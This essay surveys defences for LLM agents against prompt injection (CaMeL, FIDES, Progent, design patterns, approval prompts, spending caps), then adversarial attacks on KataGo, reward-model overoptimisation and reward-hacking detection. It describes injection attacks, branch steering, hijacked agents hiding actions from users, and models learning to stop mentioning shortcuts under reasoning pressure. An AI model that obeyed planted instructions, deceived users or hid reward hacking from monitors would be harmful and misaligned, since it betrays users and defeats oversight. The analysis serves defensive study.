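Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025, a design that is meant to make such tasks safe. It splits an agent into two language models connected by ordinary software (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice that Acme Plumbing emailed this week.

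1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the details from the email. It returns them in a format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. If the program calculates a new value from old ones, the interpreter keeps track of that too.
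5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, a set of rules about which values each tool may receive. If the rules forbid the payment, it does not go ahead without the user's approval.

The program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Acme Plumbing", subject="invoice")
invoice = reader("Extract the amount and account number", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
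```

Now suppose the email is a fake that tells the assistant to forward the user's tax records. The records aren't forwarded, because the program has no step that sends email and the planning model never receives that instruction. If the email instead gives the attacker's account number, the reading model will probably extract it as asked. The label shows that the number came from an email, so a policy that allows payments only to saved accounts will block the transfer. But if the real plumber bills \$900 for a \$600 job, the payment goes through, because the account is saved, the program does what the user asked, and no label records whether a bill is honest.

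Control-flow integrity protects against the tax-records attack. Even without a policy, untrusted data cannot add an action to the program, however persuasive it is. But protection against the false account number depends on how well someone has written the rules.

### What the separation costs

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the CaMeL paper reports that an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. No attack within the CaMeL paper's threat model succeeded. The agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens with the defence as without it.

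Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion when they tested CaMeL without policies on teams of agents, in which a coordinator delegates work to specialists. Across five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the completion rate on 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when it discovers something unexpected, unless its planner foresaw the need. In several cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the coordinator's program continued anyway.

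On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that reduction came from older models. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. A developer using GPT-5.5 would see only CaMeL's drawbacks in this test. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed.

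Open-ended work is harder still. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, found that nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on older tests struggled. CaMeL completed none of its tasks, according to *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a competing defence. *AttriGuard* (2026), which describes another, reports that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. Researchers have reason to choose tests that suit their own defences, but a planner without access to the data is bound to do badly when the data determine what to do next.

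### Looser and stricter designs

FIDES, a related design, also tracks where information came from, but it calls the planner again before each action and hides untrusted text from the planner. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Given five attempts at each of 60 tasks, the CaMeL version completed 65% and the FIDES version 67%. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

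A planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for anything that might be on it. The CaMeL plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the system completed 28% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without the defence.

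Progent, a looser approach, leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. In a small test by Narisetty and colleagues, it reduced the attack success rate on a weak open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to deceive the language model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That attack may have been poor, since disguising the harmful action as routine seems to have made the agent less likely to carry it out. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

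*INFUSE*, by contrast, found that neither Progent nor a control modelled on CaMeL clearly lowered attack success, and that Progent cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The researchers adapted both defences to a new setting and limit their conclusion to those versions. The poor results may therefore be due more to the difficulty of adapting the defences than to the original designs.

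Developers can also build narrower agents instead of general-purpose ones. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
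|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, by tampering with the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | The contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
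| Dual model | The planner refers to untrusted text by a variable name and never reads it | The text that the variable stands for |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The first action, which still depends on the message |

Map-reduce works well for an assistant that must find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. One model per file decides whether that file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have got a file included anyway by submitting a real invoice. Fixing the plan in advance gives less protection if the plan includes flexible tools. An agent with only search and move commands could still find sensitive files and put them on a public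 drive.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Foerster and colleagues show how false information can do damage through permitted actions. In an attack they call branch steering, planted content makes the reading model report something untrue, and the program then follows a branch the planner wrote for different circumstances. In their example, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice. Plans for browsing the web usually include a step to dismiss such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. A policy would have been difficult to write, because a click at a given position on the screen can log in, delete a file or buy something.

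Tasks that use text instead of clicks have the same weakness. If the user asks the assistant to pay a late fee when an invoice is overdue, whoever writes the invoice can trigger the fee. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem for these designs is tasks in which untrusted text must determine an action. They also point out that controls on actions don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, which a person may then act on. The labels can also be wrong from the start, for example if the user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

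A value can keep a trusted label even when untrusted data influenced it. Suppose a program sets the destination account for a payment to A and changes it to B only if an email contains a certain word. The email then determines where the money goes, although neither account number came from it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind.

The guarantee also doesn't extend from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to each of three agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner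 treats the coordinator's requests as trusted, so it added the email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every team of agents arranged in this way has some request that exposes the weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data. They fix this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, this stopped the attacks that had still been succeeding, but lowered the share of equipment tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points.

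### Checkers that fail together

A developer might require three models to approve a payment before it goes through. If an attack fools each of them 5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$$

or once in 8,000 attempts. But suppose an attack that fools the first model also fools each of the others with probability 0.6. The joint failure rate is then

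$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 1.8\%$$

which is 144 times higher. An attacker needs about 5,500 independent attempts for an even chance of success in the first case, and 39 in the second. Adding a fourth model would cut the failure rate twentyfold if errors were independent, but by only 40% if attacks carry over this often.

A probability of 0.6 is realistic for some attacks. In the competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. In the calculation above, those rates would give joint failure rates of 1.0% and 3.3%. Few attacks carried over from weak models to strong ones, and the organisers published 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that had failed on every closed model. These results are only a rough guide, because the targets were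 agents rather than checkers and participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

Some attacks transfer much less between models. The strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on a small model worked on only 15% of requests to a larger one, which would put the joint failure rate at about 0.1%. Attacks that people write in ordinary language may be harder to stop by using several models, because they exploit tendencies the models share. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families.

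Foerster and colleagues tested two redundant checks against branch steering. The first compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code. It caught the fake cookie notice in simple image advertisements, but not in advertisements whose code the attacker could write to match. In the second, a different model judged whether the proposed click made sense. The attackers altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the reading model gave a plausible explanation and plausible coordinates, and the second model accepted them, even at a setting strict enough to raise many false alarms. With this check, the system used 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

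Models with different training can still fail together if they all rely on evidence the attacker controls. A more useful second check on the invoice would be to compare its account number with the one Acme used last year, or to phone Acme on a number the user already had. The email's wording can't change the result of comparing two account numbers, though an attacker may still try to change the stored one.

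### Asking a person

OpenAI's browser agent asks the user to confirm some consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. Confirmation can catch errors that no label would reveal. For example, a user asked to approve a plumber's bill may remember that the plumber never came.

But people do not read every request carefully. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user will meet an attack about once every 250 days, after thousands of harmless requests for which a quick "yes" was fine. If they properly read only one request in ten, they will probably miss the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, but do not measure how often this happens. They add that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in an email with invisible characters.

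A hijacked agent may also give a false account of what it has done. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message concealed it. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks. In one, the agent marked an urgent email about a contract deadline as read, then gave the user a normal-looking inbox summary that omitted it.

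Software outside the model should therefore request approval and show the actual action. With CaMeL's labels, an interpreter could show that a \$600 payment is going to an account number that came from an email and is not among the user's saved accounts. The interpreter could also request approval only when an untrusted value is about to reach a sensitive tool, which would leave users far fewer requests to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that this kind of tracking may make human checks more effective, but the benefit depends on how many routine tasks send untrusted values to sensitive tools, as paying invoices from email always does.

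Users can reduce the number of dangerous requests too. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling it to review their email and do whatever is necessary.

### Caps and delays

A spending cap limits losses even if nobody notices the deception. If an agent can spend at most $L$ a day and someone reviews the account every $T$ days, an attacker can take at most $L \times T$ between reviews. With a daily limit of \$500 and a weekly review, the most an attacker can take is \$3,500. This bound holds for any attack, as long as software outside the model enforces the cap and the agent has no tool that can raise it.

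But the cap applies to each account separately. An attack that works on 10,000 users in the same week could take \$35 million, so the provider also needs limits across accounts. For example, it might pause payments when many agents suddenly start paying the same new recipient.

Rate limits slow down attackers who need several attempts. In the example with three checkers that share weaknesses, the attacker needed 39 attempts for an even chance of success. If the service allows one payment request to a new recipient each day, those attempts take more than five weeks, and each failure gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

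Limits of this kind do little when a single permitted action causes the whole loss. One email can carry a company's entire customer list, and one command can delete its backups. A developer can hold such actions for a day, keep a backup that the agent cannot delete, or withhold the tool. Holding an email gives somebody time to stop it, but no later limit can recover the data once it is sent. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

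## Behaviour optimised against a model

An agent can learn to behave in ways that another model handles badly, even if each of its moves is legal and each of its answers looks ordinary. An attacker therefore does not need a doctored image or a planted instruction. Researchers may cause this behaviour on purpose by training a program to beat a particular opponent. It may also arise by accident when developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second model, because the first will learn to produce whatever the second overrates.

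### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players place black and white stones to surround territory, and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

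Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to defeat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo did not change during the attack. In the games themselves, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
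2. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or to one that searches more.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After KataGo was given a rule against passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

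They repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary was trained with 14% as much computation as KataGo, and it learned a different trick. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. The trick also works on KataGo without the patch.

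| KataGo's search steps per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each. More search helped KataGo, but 10 million steps take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow to be a practical defence.

#### Why strength did not protect it

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. KataGo became strong by playing opponents that were trying to play well, and those games rarely led to the positions in which it fails.

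In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and real self-play visits very few of them. KataGo's training opponent also had the same weakness as KataGo. If neither side evaluates a ring of stones as being in danger, neither will attack it, and the training games will contain no evidence of the mistake.

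Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. As with jailbreaks, an attacker can practise on a public system before attacking the target.

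### Three defences and their new attackers

Go should be one of the easier domains in which to achieve robustness. Attackers have few legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and a novice can learn in a few minutes to avoid the ring trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, started from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The resulting networks almost never lost to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network using 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks, which had trained on more than twice as many of these positions.

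The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional design had caused the blind spot. It replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

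| Defence | New adversary | Search steps per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Uses an unrelated trick | 512 | 91% |
| | Uses a variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
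| | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Uses a variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, and nearly all the successful attacks were versions of the ring trick. The exception was a trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, although a rule against repeating positions forbids it. The adversary that used this trick needed only 6% as much training computation as the network it beat.

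The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, and the separately trained adversary hardly ever won once KataGo used 4,096 search steps. But the ninth adversary, trained with 26% of the computation used to train its victim, still won 42% of games at a much higher search setting. The rings in these attacks differ in size, position and the stones inside them. People consider these differences minor and can defend against all the variants in much the same way, but the networks seem to have learned each variant separately.

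Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Finding the attacks was slower, and over nine rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. The vision transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are an unlikely cause of the vulnerability and self-play is a likely one. Methods that train against a varied population of opponents might do better, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them. The newest network in the study dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how well later versions of KataGo would resist attack.

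### Altering what an agent observes

Wang and colleagues note that most earlier attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning had altered the agents' observations. To define this problem, let $s_t$ be the true state of the world at step $t$. An adversary $\nu$ shows the agent a false state $\hat{s}_t$ from a permitted set $B(s_t)$, such as all readings within a sensor's normal margin of error. The agent follows its policy $\pi$ and chooses an action $a_t$ based on $\hat{s}_t$, but the world responds to that action from the true state $s_t$. The defender wants the policy that does best against the worst adversary:

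$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\qquad\text{with } \hat{s}_t=\nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

This resembles the min-max problem for images, except that the errors can accumulate. Suppose a self-driving car is 20 metres behind a lorry and tries to match its speed. If an attacker can raise the lorry's measured speed by half a metre per second, the car gains half a metre on it every second and hits it after 40 seconds. No single reading is wrong enough to look suspicious. A separate measurement of the distance would reveal the problem, provided the attacker can't alter that too.

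Training alone cannot defend against some attacks. If an attacker can make a clear road and a blocked road produce the same sensor reading, a driving agent has to treat them alike. It will either brake when the road is clear or crash when it is blocked, and only an independent source of information can help.

An attacker who can alter observations may also have easier options. Other researchers made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board it saw, when it was using fewer than 50 search steps. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who can force moves on an opponent could make it resign instead. They consider an adversary that acts within the rules more realistic.

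Robots and vehicles also share their surroundings with others who can act against them. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), GPT-4o, a language model, designed rewards for attacking agents in simulated robotics and driving tasks. In each round it wrote four reward functions, the researchers trained a separate attacker on each, and GPT-4o picked the most effective one to guide the next round. In a sumo-wrestling task, the reward favoured stability early in training and aggression later. These attackers disrupted their victims more effectively than attackers with fixed or generic rewards. The results come only from simulation, but they suggest that an attacker may not need to tamper with a car's sensors if it can exploit how the car reacts to other traffic.

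### Optimising a learned reward

Many developers use a reward model as a proxy objective when training language models. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Measuring the effect with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the comparisons. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

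They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores change the language model's weights. To compare different amounts of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model:

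$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(x)}\right]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ after optimisation and $\pi_{\text{init}}(x)$ is its probability before. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the true score $R$ closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reverses them.

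#### One curve, worked through

For best-of-$n$ selection, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the true score peaks where $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, which gives $d=2$.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 |
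| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from 10,000 answers is slightly worse than choosing from 10, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. A developer who saw only the reward model's scores would not notice the decline, because those scores would keep improving.

In reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula fails very close to $d=0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-$n$ formula more strictly. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

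#### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected true score of an answer that the reward model scores at $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\hat{x}\times\frac{\text{variance of the true score}}{\text{variance of the true score}+\text{variance of the noise}}$$

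If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the reward model's score is real improvement. The answers improve less than the score suggests, but more optimisation never makes them worse.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better. In other experiments, they had seen language models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

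Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training comparisons also helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between reward-model score and true score was almost the same for both. This is some evidence against the worry that stronger models will exploit a given reward model more, but it comes from only two sizes of an old model. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

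Some newer methods learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods well when another model's judgements are used in place of the true score. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, however.

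### Making reward models harder to exploit

Developers can train a reward model against attacks, much as others train image classifiers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does this for models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. One model inserts a subtle error into a correct step, and the reward model has to detect it. The first model is rewarded when the reward model misses the error, so the errors should become harder to detect as training goes on.

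The most useful test of a hardened reward model is to optimise against it, because every training run is a new search for its current weaknesses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) did this with two language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on the scores of a hardened reward model stayed closer to their starting point than models trained on those of an ordinary one. A separate language model, used as a judge, also preferred their answers on two standard sets of prompts.

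These results are consistent with the hardened reward model being harder to exploit. But the smaller change could also mean that the model's rewards created a weaker incentive to change. The judge is also a proxy, and may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Human ratings of the same answers would be better evidence.

Another approach is to leave the reward model unchanged and monitor for exploitation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one program, the "hacker", to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model, and a second, the "auditor", to recognise the resulting answers from the reward model's internal signals. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. A hacker trained to game programming tasks also became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter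 users or agree with them), although it was not rewarded for sycophancy.

Results in Go suggest some caution about all these methods. KataGo also resisted the attacks it had trained on, but it lost once somebody trained a new opponent for long enough. A reward model that holds up in one optimisation run may fail in a longer one, and developers do not yet know how much extra data delays the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law relating over-optimisation to the number of human comparisons, although collecting more comparisons is an obvious remedy.

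### Would a fully robust proxy be safe to optimise?

Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument for robust proxies depends on what "robust" means. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of an outcome $x$ and $P(x)$ the proxy's score for it. Suppose that the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$ on any outcome the optimiser can reach. If $\hat{x}$ has the highest proxy score and $x^{*}$ has the highest true value, then

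$$V(\hat{x})\;\ge\;P(\hat{x})-\epsilon\;\ge\;P(x^{*})-\epsilon\;\ge\;V(x^{*})-2\epsilon$$

The claim is true on this definition, because optimising a proxy that is never off by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale leads to a choice whose true score is at most 2 points below the best available, however powerful the optimiser is.

The condition has to hold for every reachable outcome, so a low average error is not enough. Suppose a proxy scores answers almost perfectly but greatly overrates one in a million. An answer picked at random will almost never be an overrated one, but a random sample of a million answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and anyone who then picks the highest-scoring answer will select it.

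#### A proxy that is robust and wrong

A proxy can also resist every attack and still give the wrong scores. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that, trained on human feedback, learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If a reward model perfectly predicted, for every possible video, whether people would say the hand had grasped the ball, no attack could make its scores differ from their answers. It would still reward the fake grasp, because people would mistake it for a real one.

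Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. They acknowledge that their experiments leave out a second gap, because the labels can also differ from what people really want. Better robustness narrows only the first gap. It could even hide the second, since a developer who finds no exploits may conclude that the scores are right.

Training the proxy against attacks runs into the same difficulty, because somebody has to supply the right score for each attack. People may not know the right score for an elaborate business plan or a long computer program written by a very capable model, and developers need a proxy most in these cases.

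#### A correct objective with a flawed agent

Another gap in the argument is that an agent trained on a perfect objective can still have exploitable flaws. KataGo was trained to win at Go under the game's rules, and a computer can check exactly who has won, so there was no proxy error. The trained program still had a blind spot that an amateur could exploit. A perfect objective gives the right score to whatever behaviour it evaluates, but this does not guarantee that training will produce good behaviour in situations that rarely came up. A fully robust model of human values would thus remove one source of failure, but the agent trained on it would also have to be robust.

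#### Whether full robustness is necessary

Some people are less worried about this problem because developers do not have to optimise one fixed reward model without limit. They can stop early, collect new human comparisons of the language model's latest answers, and train a new reward model on them. The reward model then needs to be accurate only for answers like the current ones, which is far easier than resisting every possible attack.

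Gao and colleagues' formula supports this up to a point. If the constants stay the same and distances add up, splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds raises the final true score by

$$\beta\,d\log k$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, one reinforcement-learning run to $d=4$ ends with a true score of 1.2, down from a peak of 1.36. Four rounds of length 1, each with a new reward model, would reach 4.0. The gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $k$, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. The formula must fail when the rounds become very short.

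Repeated feedback works well for mistakes that people can see. It works less well if the language model learns to produce answers that look better than they are, because the new comparisons will reward those too. Early stopping has a related weakness, since a developer needs some measure of true quality to know when it has peaked. A common alternative is to penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true score at a given distance from the starting point, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings.

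A proxy needs to be more robust the further the developer wants to optimise against it and the more serious a mistake could be. If the worst result is a long-winded answer, frequent correction is probably enough. But if a single overrated action could do irreversible harm, the proxy must score that action correctly the first time the optimiser finds it.

### Detecting exploitation

Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes take shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, so a model can learn these shortcuts without malice. *why do models task game*, an investigation of several recent models, found that whether DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will behave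 the same way when it expects closer checking.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence because models often mention there that they are taking a shortcut. Developers may want to penalise such passages, which would make the reward depend on the written reasoning as well. To estimate the effect of such a reward, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

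| Change over the course of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although the solutions had become worse. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair guide to how many the model took, the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning roughly quadrupled.

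In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in the other run, although the evidence comes from only two runs. The written reasoning had become another proxy objective, and the model learned to score well on it by not mentioning shortcuts. A developer who keeps the reasoning out of the reward can still penalise shortcuts found in the finished work and use the reasoning to check whether the penalty is working.
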